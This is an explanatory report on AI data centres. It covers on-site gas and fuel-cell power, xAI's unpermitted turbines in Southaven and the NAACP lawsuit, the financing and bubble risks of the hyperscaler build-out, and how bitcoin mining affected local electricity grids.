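Reciprocating engines have pistons, like car engines, and produce only a few megawatts each, so one Texas campus will need 620 of them. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit about 92% less nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, than turbines do. Their main manufacturer, Bloom Energy, can make only about 1 GW of fuel cells a year, but one project in New Mexico plans to use 2.45 GW.

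The fuel cell price is an estimate, calculated by dividing a $2.65 billion purchase by the 900 MW planned for a Wyoming campus. The companies have not confirmed that the purchase is for that site.

An isolated site needs batteries because it has no wider grid to absorb its swings in demand. Spencer and Singh describe a block of AI servers whose load rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical small turbine can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 50 MW unit would take almost a minute to match that increase. At Bowling Green, Ohio, a 350 MW gas plant for Meta will have 339 MW of batteries that can run for two hours.

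### Why an isolated site must overbuild

A data centre isolated from the grid needs spare generators because it cannot draw on the grid's hundreds of plants when one of its own fails. Spencer and Singh find that gas turbines are available 85% to 95% of the time, and they estimate that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand.

Suppose a 100 MW data centre uses 25 MW turbines. Four can carry the load. To keep running when one is under repair and another fails, it needs six, or 150 MW. The same two spares give different results with other sizes of unit. The last column assumes that each unit is available 95% of the time and that units fail independently:

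| Unit size | Units needed to run | Units installed | Excess capacity | Hours short of full power per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 2 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 25 MW | 4 | 6 | 50% | 20 |
| 10 MW | 10 | 12 | 20% | 171 |

With small units, two spares add little capacity, but three failures at once are more likely. Adding two more 10 MW units cuts the power shortage to about 4 hours a year, the same as with the 50 MW units, with only 40% excess capacity. This is one reason developers like small machines. Availability matters even more. If the six 25 MW turbines were available only 85% of the time, the site would be short of power for about 415 hours a year.

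Data centres typically aim for no more than about five minutes of interruption a year, so even 4 hours is too much for a service with users waiting. Training can tolerate longer interruptions because it can resume from a checkpoint. Extra turbines also don't protect against a failure of the gas pipeline that supplies them all, so some sites need turbines that can burn stored liquid fuel, or separate diesel generators.

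Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site power as reliable as the grid would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour in Europe, where gas costs more. Industrial customers in the European Union pay an average of $150 per megawatt-hour for grid power. This difference helps explain why nearly all the projects are in the United States.

### How much will be built

Spencer and Singh used satellite images to follow 63 planned on-site power plants with a total capacity of 50 GW. By February 2026, developers had begun clearing land or putting up structures for about a fifth of that capacity. About 5% was complete, the same as a year earlier, and construction had not started on the other 75%.

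One forecast is for 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030. After allowing for spare units, those plants would serve 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. S&P Global expects on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW of demand in North America alone by the end of the decade. Its figure is higher partly because it includes plants that don't run on gas.

Both forecasts are far below what developers have announced. Thomas counts about 90 GW of planned on-site capacity in the United States, of which 2 GW was operating in mid-2026. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives 114 GW worldwide. Martos counts 189 GW in the United States, but that figure also includes plants away from the data centres they would serve.

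A developer can announce a plant at little cost, before it has a tenant, turbines or a permit. The 4.5 GW Homer City project in Pennsylvania had not named a main tenant when Thomas reviewed it. New Mexico blocked the pipeline that was to supply the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned there. Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for the New Jersey gas plant that most of its Microsoft contract depends on. Martos found that almost a quarter of the gas projects for data centres had no planned opening year. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027, depending largely on such delays.

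### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

About three quarters of the on-site capacity that Thomas found operating belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. xAI brought mobile gas generators to its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and switched on the first computers about three months later. According to Spencer and Singh, the site had more than 400 MW of turbines at first, and xAI reduced that capacity after getting a 150 MW grid connection and batteries.

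The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI ran at least 35 turbines at Colossus without the required permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The local regulator had treated the turbines as "nonroad engines", a category for movable equipment that needs no permit before installation. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board upheld a permit for the site. A month later the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that such turbines were exempt.

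The main legal fight is over a second plant, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers the Colossus 2 data centre. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines there would not need permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

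The number of turbines then grew quickly. In its complaint, the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI installed 27 between August and December 2025. Gizmodo reported that the regulator counted 46 by early May 2026. In June the NAACP's lawyers put the number at 59 in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens bring cases when regulators don't. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits and pollution controls. It argued that the turbines, which weighed 200,000 pounds and were over 100 feet long, were not mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI replied that it had relied on the regulator's exemption and that the NAACP had no right to sue. Green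 Building Law Update (2026) defended the turbines as a short-term power source until the grid connection was ready.

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that shutting off the power would threaten national security because the data centres support military operations, according to Mississippi Free Press. The court refused on 19 October.

On 30 October, Judge Debra M. Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the state's air rules and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* says the ruling found that the plant "likely violated" those rules. The ruling doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law or what it should pay.

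After a hearing on 9 and 10 November, Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the plant (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The permit weakens the argument that the plant is only needed until grid power is available. It doesn't settle whether xAI needed permits for the turbines it had already been running.

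The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a year could cost up to $45 million, which a 300 MW data centre would earn in about five days at Thomas's estimate of revenue. If the court counted 27 turbines as separate violations, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. Penalties at the lower end would do little to deter a developer from starting without a permit.

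### Pollution near the plant

The NAACP says the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of over 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The increase to 59 turbines explains only part of the difference, since they would emit about 3,700 tons at the original rate per turbine.

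These figures are for the turbines' potential emissions. The concentrations that neighbours breathe also depend on running hours, pollution controls, wind and distance, so the figures alone can't establish how much harm the plant has done. Potential emissions this large make the permits important, because regulators use them to enforce the federal requirement that major new sources use the best available pollution controls. Fuel cells with 92% lower emissions would have cut the 1,700 tons to about 140.

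Residents also complain about noise. In a proposed class action, Southaven residents say the plant has reduced their quality of life and the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies have asked the court to throw out several claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories". In Virginia, neighbours of a Vantage data centre compare the sound of its eight turbines, which run day and night, to jet engines. Some live a few hundred feet away, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

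### Relief for the grid, and plants with one customer

A data centre with no grid connection adds nothing to the grid's peak load, so it doesn't make other customers pay for new lines or higher capacity prices. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas plants to serve 9 to 20 GW of demand by 2030. That is more than PJM's latest capacity shortfall of 6.8 GW, although many of the plants will be outside PJM.

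The relief is only partial, because on-site plants compete with utilities for gas and turbines, though Spencer and Singh found that only about 10% of US turbine orders in 2025 were for plants that would power data centres directly. The relief may also be temporary. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso, Texas, will serve only its data centre for five years and may then join the local grid. If the data centre connects too, the utility will have to plan for its demand but could also draw power from the plant at peak times.

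A gas turbine with 40% efficiency emits 0.45 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, 25% more than a new combined-cycle plant. A grid that meets new demand mostly with gas and some coal emits about the same amount per additional megawatt-hour, while one that adds wind and solar farms emits much less. The turbine's local pollution is harder to justify than its CO2 emissions, because an efficient plant with good controls could produce the same electricity farther from people's homes.

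An isolated plant also has no other customer for its electricity if its data centre closes. If its turbines are mounted on trailers, the owner can move them and should find buyers while new turbines are scarce. A permanent plant with no grid connection would be worth much less. At Bowling Green, the energy company Williams is building the gas plant under a ten-year agreement with Meta, although such plants can run for decades. If Meta left after ten years, Williams and its lenders would bear the loss unless they found another customer or a utility agreed to connect the plant.

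## How the build-out is financed and what could go wrong

The IEA says data centre investment has grown too large for technology companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so growth in electricity demand depends partly on how much investors expect AI to earn. A company that builds a gas plant for a single data centre could lose money if the data centre loses its tenant. Those who pay for the building and the chips face a similar risk, with far more money at stake.

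### How much companies are spending

Capital spending (money spent on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects a further 75% rise in 2026. The five companies' capital spending is now greater than global investment in oil and gas production.

Results for the third quarter of 2026 fit that forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total. Amazon and Google have told investors to expect more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies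 will probably reach $1 trillion. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

Not all of this money goes into AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion was for its cloud business, AWS.

Longer projections are hard to compare because they cover different things:

| Forecaster | Amount | Period | What it covers |
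|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (July 2025) | $2.9 trillion | Through 2028 | Data centres, without the power supply built for them |
| Citigroup | Over $2.8 trillion | Through 2029 | AI infrastructure bought by large technology companies |
| IEA | $3.9 trillion | 2026–2030 | Data centres worldwide |
| Brookings | $10.3 trillion | 2025–2032 | AI investment in the United States |

The Citigroup and Brookings figures come from Arshad. If the four companies keep spending at their 2026 rate, they would pass Citigroup's total in less than four years, so that projection now looks low. Brookings's total averages $1.3 trillion a year in the United States alone, well above the four companies' worldwide spending.

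### Following the money through one project

At Spencer and Singh's prices, a 1 GW AI campus costs $40 billion to $50 billion. Google says about 65% of its latest spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and network equipment and 35% on data centres. If a $45 billion campus had the same split, servers and network equipment would cost about $29 billion, and everything else, including the building, power equipment and cooling, would cost about $16 billion.

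The developer usually pays for the land and the grid connection itself, because few lenders will finance a site without a tenant. It then looks for a hyperscaler to lease the site. To repay $15.75 billion over 20 years, the project would need $1.85 billion a year if investors wanted a 10% return, but only $1.37 billion if they accepted 6%. A lease with a company as financially strong as Microsoft can lower the return investors require by much of that difference.

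The developer next sets up a special-purpose company, which owns only this project and borrows against it. If the project fails, lenders can normally claim the project's assets but not the developer's other property. Banks often lend the money for construction, and longer-term investors replace them once the tenant starts paying rent. If lenders are nervous when the building is finished, the developer may be unable to replace the construction loan.

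The tenant usually buys the chips itself. Some hyperscalers rent computing capacity, chips included, from a neocloud, a company such as Nebius or CoreWeave that specialises in AI computing. The neocloud then has to finance the chips too. In both cases, the money to repay the financing must ultimately come from paying AI customers or from the tenant's other business.

Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers' own cash to cover $1.4 trillion of the $2.9 trillion in spending it projected, just under half, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026). Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets, would supply $800 billion. Private equity, venture capital and government funds would add $350 billion, and ordinary company bonds $200 billion. The remaining $150 billion would come from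 securitisation, in which a company sells bonds backed by assets such as the rents from several data centres.

Borrowing has already exceeded that plan. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

### Leases and guarantees that do not count as debt

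Meta has arranged for other investors to own most of two data centres that it will use in Louisiana and Texas. It has committed to invest 20% of the $41 billion they are expected to cost, and will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the other 80% of the Louisiana venture, which sold bonds privately to the asset manager PIMCO and others.

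When Meta announced the Louisiana deal in October 2025, it said the first lease would run for only four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed investors the value of the site, up to a limit, if it leaves during the first 16 years. Meta can therefore leave, but it may have to pay a large sum if data centres have lost value by then.

Commitments like these are now larger than the companies' debts. The US Federal Reserve found that seven companies had about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). Their balance-sheet debt was just over $800 billion (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026). The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' combined debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion.

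EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes purchase commitments, for which the companies will receive something in return. It is therefore not a forecast of losses. Google alone has committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, and has another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases on sites it does not yet occupy. These commitments will benefit Google if AI demand keeps growing, but if demand weakens, it will have to pay for computing capacity it cannot use, unless it can renegotiate.

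### Loans secured on chips

In August 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, using Nvidia's H100 chips as security. A loan like this lets a young company buy chips it could not otherwise afford. If the company stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them.

Chips can lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan. If a company borrows $7 billion against $10 billion of chips and repays it in equal parts over five years, it still owes $4.2 billion after two years. If newer chips have by then cut the resale value of the old ones to 30% of their original price, the lenders can recover only $3 billion by selling them. The shortfall would be larger if several neoclouds failed together and their lenders all tried to sell chips at once.

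Chipmakers often reassure lenders by guaranteeing a minimum resale value for their chips, according to the Federal Reserve stability report summarised in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). This moves the risk to a stronger company but raises that company's losses in a downturn. If a chipmaker had guaranteed that the chips in the example would still be worth $4.2 billion, it would owe the lenders $1.2 billion, and would have to pay while cheap second-hand chips were taking sales from its new ones.

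### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and owns some of its shares. In September 2025 it also agreed to buy, through April 2032, computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The agreement helps CoreWeave borrow to buy more Nvidia chips. Such arrangements are called circular financing because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

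The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which investors provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Even if the AI companies spent all the financing on those commitments, they would still need $450 billion from customers or new investors.

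Suppliers have financed their customers before, and the practice can be sound. Aircraft makers lend money to airlines, and an AI company with good products may only need help with its first few years of costs. The danger is that the supplier's investment in a customer and its expected sales to that customer can fall together. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

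### What one gigawatt has to earn

To repay what it cost, the $45 billion campus must earn back the price of the chips before they become obsolete, and the price of the building over a longer period. The equal annual payment that repays a cost over n years and gives investors a return r is:

annual payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

With a 10% return, the payment on $29.25 billion of chips and other computing equipment over five years is $7.72 billion. The payment on the other $15.75 billion over 20 years is $1.85 billion. The campus's 7 TWh of electricity a year costs $0.42 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. The computers' useful life has by far the largest effect on the total:

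| $ billion a year | 3-year chips | 5-year chips | 7-year chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 11.76 | 7.72 | 6.01 |
| Building and everything in it except computers | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Electricity | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Revenue needed | 14.03 | 9.99 | 8.28 |

The campus therefore needs revenue of about $10 billion a year if its chips last five years. Across the IEA's full range of construction costs, the figure would be $8.9 billion to $11 billion. Staff, repairs, taxes and a higher proportion of expensive chips would all raise it. Google designs many of its own chips, so a developer that buys from Nvidia may spend more than 65% of its budget on computers.

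Microsoft pays Nebius the equivalent of $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year under their contract. That revenue exceeds the cost if the chips last five years, about equals it if they last four, and falls short if they last three. The contract runs for five years, so if the chips become obsolete after three, Microsoft will have overpaid for the last two. Nebius is protected as long as Microsoft pays and the site works.

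Microsoft, in turn, has to earn the money from its own customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, when it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity. That is about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, barely more than the example campus needs. But according to Epoch AI, only about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 served users. That half earned around $21 billion per gigawatt, roughly twice its cost, while the rest was used for research and training that had not yet earned anything. OpenAI could therefore make a good profit on each customer while losing money as a company.

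The gap is wider for the industry as a whole. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 would buy about 16 GW, which would need to earn $162 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was an eighth of that. If the companies spend another $1 trillion in 2027, the two years' investment will need to earn $384 billion a year. Some of the equipment will serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers, so AI does not have to earn the full amount. OpenAI's revenue had grown tenfold in two years. The same growth over the next two years would take it to $200 billion, but very few companies have sustained such growth from so large a base.

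### The argument that AI investment is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay for future income that never arrives. The argument that AI is in a bubble rests on four premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Spending is running far ahead of revenue, as the example above shows. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

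A company that builds for future customers has to spend money before they pay, so negative cash flow does not show that AI is unprofitable. Part of Google's $9.1 billion outflow was a European Commission fine. Revenue is also growing quickly. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes strong AI demand at Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon. However, circular deals produce some of the revenue growth, and revenue from a customer that can only pay with a supplier's investment is poor evidence of lasting demand.

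Because AI chips have short lives, an AI data centre is less able than a power plant to go years without customers. The IMF warns that advanced chips could become obsolete within two years, although Google generally uses a six-year life in its accounts. If hyperscalers' assets lasted three years on average instead of the current seven, the IMF estimates that their combined operating profit would fall by more than nine percentage points of revenue. Their fixed assets equal 46% of a year's revenue, so the shorter life would raise annual depreciation from 6.6% of revenue to 15.3%, an increase close to the IMF's estimate.

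Nvidia's GB200 does about 1.8 times as much computation per watt as the H100, which is a good reason to replace H100s at a site that has no more power. But while customers are waiting for computing, the owner can still use the old chips elsewhere or rent them out more cheaply. Chips lose most of their value when faster ones are plentiful, so their useful life depends on how long the shortage of computing lasts.

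A small number of customers account for much of the promised revenue. In the 14 deals the IMF examined, a handful of AI companies received most of the financing and made most of the commitments. Their landlords and suppliers say capacity is so scarce that another tenant would quickly take any empty site. This is plausible if one company fails because a rival has a better model, but much less so if it fails because customers will not pay for AI, since its rivals would then be giving up space too.

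Borrowing to finance the build-out has grown quickly. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of borrowing tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Borrowers tied to advanced computing now account for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds (those rated relatively safe) issued by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. Stan reports that hyperscalers alone issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, while the Bank of England estimates 8%.

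Hyperscalers can carry much more debt than most companies because they have large, profitable businesses outside AI. The IMF estimates that even with a three-year asset life, their debt would rise from $800 billion to just over $1 trillion, and lenders would want about 0.6 percentage points more interest. On $1 trillion, that is $6 billion a year, which is small compared with their capital spending. The IMF regards obsolescence mainly as a business risk for these companies, not an immediate threat to the financial system.

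Large technology companies could rely more on their own cash to finance the build-out in 2025 than they can now. The Federal Reserve notes that strong cash flows limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors "We can fund this plan", and he is probably right about Amazon. Neoclouds have more debt and lower profits, and they don't have another large business, such as online retail or search, to fall back on.

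The evidence supports the concern that some companies have borrowed on the assumption that revenue will keep multiplying and chips will stay scarce. Those companies could fail even if AI use continues to grow. The evidence does not support the broader claim that AI has no paying customers.

### Who would lose money

Shareholders lose money before lenders do. Suppose shareholders put $3.15 billion into the special-purpose company that owns the $15.75 billion building, and lenders provide the other $12.6 billion. If the tenant leaves and the building's value falls by 40%, to $9.45 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose a quarter of their money. If the tenant had guaranteed the building's full value, it would owe the $6.3 billion shortfall and neither group would lose anything.

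If AI revenue fell, a landlord's loss would depend mainly on its lease. A landlord with a 15-year lease to Microsoft would lose little, whereas one with a four-year lease could soon have an empty building designed for a single purpose. The building's location and grid connection would still be valuable if other companies wanted to expand.

Equipment makers could lose sales, the value of their investments in customers, and money they owe under guarantees. These losses would come at the same time, so the total could be larger than the loss from a fall in orders alone. A chipmaker that had never invested in its customers would still lose sales but would keep the cash from earlier years.

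The Federal Reserve puts the largest US banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion, including loans to technology companies, developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in financing computing. Banks will lose far less than that if most borrowers keep paying. But a bank that has lent to a developer, to a fund that lends to the developer, and to the developer's utility is less diversified than its list of borrowers suggests.

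In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that market swings had caused little damage elsewhere and that the UK financial system had been resilient. A fall in share prices does more harm when investors have borrowed to buy shares, because they may have to sell other assets, such as government bonds, to repay their loans. Stan reports that hedge funds' share positions and investors' loans for buying shares now equal about 15% of advanced economies' annual output.

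Officials have become more worried during 2026. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87% of respondents named AI as an important risk to US financial stability, up from 50% in May (赵, 2026, *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*). Their concerns included share prices, debt and AI-driven cyberattacks. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress is now more likely to spread from one market to another. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit banks' exposure to AI and private credit, partly by making banks hold more capital against it.

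None of these institutions predicts a crash, and they note that AI investment has supported economic growth. A sudden halt would therefore reduce employment and income outside the technology industry. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for money may be pushing up interest rates, so a halt might also make borrowing cheaper for everyone else.

### What a bust would do to electricity demand

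A data centre can be worth running even if it has bankrupted its owner. Once it is built, the cost of the chips and building no longer affects whether to keep it running. Electricity for the 1 GW campus costs $0.42 billion a year. If the price of computing fell by 90%, a campus that had earned $11.6 billion a year would still earn $1.16 billion, which would cover the electricity and leave $0.74 billion for staff and repairs. That would not be enough to repay the original investors, but the lenders would probably rather run or sell the campus than shut it down.

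A buyer that paid $15 billion for the campus instead of $45 billion could charge much less for computing. If the chips still had five years of useful life, the buyer would need to earn about $3.6 billion a year instead of $10 billion. Cheaper computing would make new uses worthwhile, so a financial bust could increase the use of existing data centres.

Construction would fall much more. If the four companies halved their spending from the 2026 level, they would save about $365 billion a year, enough to buy 8 GW of capacity. At the 48% average use in the IEA's model, that capacity would have consumed 34 TWh a year, about half of what data centres added to world demand in 2025. The effect would take a year or more to appear, because developers would finish many of the sites already under construction. Some of the lost spending would have replaced old chips, so owners would keep those chips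 longer and use more electricity for each computation.

A lasting fall in the use of computing would instead reduce the power used by data centres that were already running. This could happen if customers found that AI agents did not save them enough money, or if efficiency improved faster than people found new uses for computing. Power use would fall by a smaller percentage than the work. If the server in the earlier example did 30% less work, its average draw would fall by only 21%, from 6.8 kW to 5.4 kW, because it uses power even when idle. Operators would save more power by moving the work onto fewer servers and switching the rest off.

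A financial bust would mostly threaten power plants and lines planned for data centres that have not opened. A lasting fall in demand for computing would also threaten the plants and lines that serve existing sites, and regulators would have to decide how much of the cost to pass on to ratepayers. Share prices would fall in both cases, but meter readings would show which had happened. If neoclouds went bankrupt while their data centres kept drawing as much power as before, investors would have paid too much for computing that people still wanted.

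## Cryptocurrency mining as a comparison

Bitcoin mining became a large load on electricity grids several years before AI did, and it has already been through several crashes. Its history shows how an energy-intensive computing industry affects a small town's electricity supply, and how quickly such an industry can leave. Mining is a poorer guide to how much electricity AI will use, because the price of bitcoin limits how much miners can afford to spend on power.

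### Why electricity use follows the price

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Its users share a record of payments, and companies called miners run computers that compete to add the next batch of payments to it. To win, a computer has to find a number that passes a mathematical test, which it can only do by repeated guessing. About every ten minutes, a winner receives new bitcoins, currently 3.125, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

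When the price of bitcoin rises, the reward is worth more, so miners add machines. The software then makes the test harder to keep the pace at one reward every ten minutes, so the extra machines produce no extra coins and each machine earns less. Miners keep adding machines until another one would cost as much to run as it earns.

If they spent all the income from new coins on electricity, they would use:

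maximum electricity use = coins issued per year × price per coin / price of electricity

The network issues 3.125 × 6 × 8,760 = 164,250 coins a year. At $100,000 a coin and $50 per megawatt-hour, the ceiling is about 330 TWh. The price is now much lower. It fell almost 14% on 3 December 2026, after US security agencies urged upgrades to the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Two days later it was $43,230, as reported in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026). At that price:

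164,250 × $43,230 / $50 = 142 million megawatt-hours, or 142 TWh.

Actual use is normally below the ceiling because miners have other costs and want a profit. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2025) surveyed 49 mining companies and found a median electricity cost of $45 per megawatt-hour and a median total running cost of $55.50, excluding the cost of buying the machines.

The same researchers estimated that mining used 138 TWh a year in mid-2024. Their preliminary figure for December 2025 is about 190 TWh, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. That is roughly 40% of what the IEA estimates all data centres used in 2025. Estimates for the United States are much less certain, ranging from 25 to 91 TWh for 2023. In early 2024 the EIA tried to make miners report their electricity use, but it withdrew the survey after miners sued.

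If miners still use anything like 190 TWh, many of them are losing money. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, compares two machines at the income miners could expect on 6 December:

| | Newer machine (S21 XP) | Older machine (S19K Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 3,645 W | 2,760 W |
| Income per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Electricity per day at 5 cents per kWh | $4.37 | $3.31 |
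| Gain or loss per day | +$0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Highest electricity price it can cover | 5.9 cents | 3.5 cents |

As owners switch off machines like the older one, the test gets easier and the remaining machines earn more. The next adjustment should make the test about 6.6% easier, but it would have to become 31% easier for the older machine to break even at 5 cents.

More efficient machines don't lower the ceiling. If every miner doubled its guesses per unit of electricity, the test would become twice as hard, and the same income would pay for the same amount of power. The rebound, in the sense used earlier for AI, is close to 100%. But the reward halves about every four years. After the next halving, due in 2028, the ceiling at today's prices would be 71 TWh.

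Forecasts of mining's electricity use can be far too high if they ignore the limit set by miners' revenue. A study for the US Department of Energy projected that American miners might use between 60 and 480 TWh in 2028, depending on machine efficiency and on whether the bitcoin price doubled or quintupled. At $50 per megawatt-hour, 480 TWh costs $24 billion. To earn that much from new coins, American miners would have to receive every coin issued worldwide and sell each for $146,000, or $292,000 after the rate of issue halves.

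### What mining did to local grids

Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, had cheap electricity and attracted two mining companies by 2017. During a cold winter the city needed more than its usual supply and had to buy the rest at higher prices. The miners added nearly $10 to the average household's bill for January 2018. In March the city council stopped new mining for 18 months.

An example shows why a modest load can do this. Suppose a town can buy 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and pays $100 for anything above that. Its residents and shops use 95 MW. When a 15 MW mine opens, the town buys 10 MW at the higher price, and the average cost rises from $20 to about $27. If everyone pays the average, existing customers' power costs 36% more, although the mine accounts for only about 14% of demand.

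Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, estimated how mining affected what customers paid for electricity across upstate New York. They used changes in the bitcoin price, which affects miners' demand for electricity but doesn't directly affect households' demand. Simply comparing electricity prices with consumption would have been misleading, because cold weather raises both. From monthly data, they estimated how much local wholesale prices rose with the bitcoin price and how households and small businesses responded. They then calculated what customers would have paid without mining.

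| | Extra cost per customer per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $88 | $204 million |
| Small businesses | $168 | $92 million |

Local governments collected almost $40 million more in tax, which offset about 14% of the cost. The researchers found mines in only 15 communities, but the regional market spread the higher prices well beyond them. For a household, $88 a year is about $7 a month, not far from the $9.40 that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centres through the capacity market.

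The method works only if nothing else raised power prices when bitcoin was expensive. Bitcoin's price peaked in the same cold winter that strained Plattsburgh's supply. The estimates barely changed when Benetton and colleagues removed the effects of weather, but other causes, such as the price of gas, are harder to rule out. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the computers are doing, and Benetton and colleagues note that it applies equally to data centres.

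In China, where provinces fixed electricity prices, mining could not raise bills in the same way. Benetton and colleagues studied inland cities and found that after miners arrived, wages fell by 10% and business investment by 19% compared with similar cities. They attribute the declines to miners using power that other businesses needed. These effects are very large for one industry, and they inferred the electricity rationing from economic data instead of measuring it.

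Chelan County in Washington state sold hydropower to households for less than 3 cents per kWh. Its public utility stopped accepting applications from cryptocurrency miners in March 2018 and later charged them a separate, higher rate. New York began letting municipal utilities charge miners higher rates in 2018.

Miners also created new demand for power from old fossil-fuel plants. Atlas bought Greenidge, a closed coal plant in New York, converted it to gas, restarted it in 2017 and later installed mining machines there. Its finance chief said of the choice between selling power and mining, "we do whichever is more profitable at any given time". In 2022 the state paused permits for new mines for two years while it studied their environmental effects. By 2025, 11 mining operators in the state had a combined demand of 7.7 TWh a year, of which on-site generation supplied 1.6 TWh.

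### After a ban or a crash

China hosted 65% to 82% of the world's mining for most of the decade before it banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021. The network lost about half its computing power between May and July that year, then recovered it within months as miners shipped machines abroad or resumed mining illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had 38% of mining by December, China 21% and Kazakhstan 13%.

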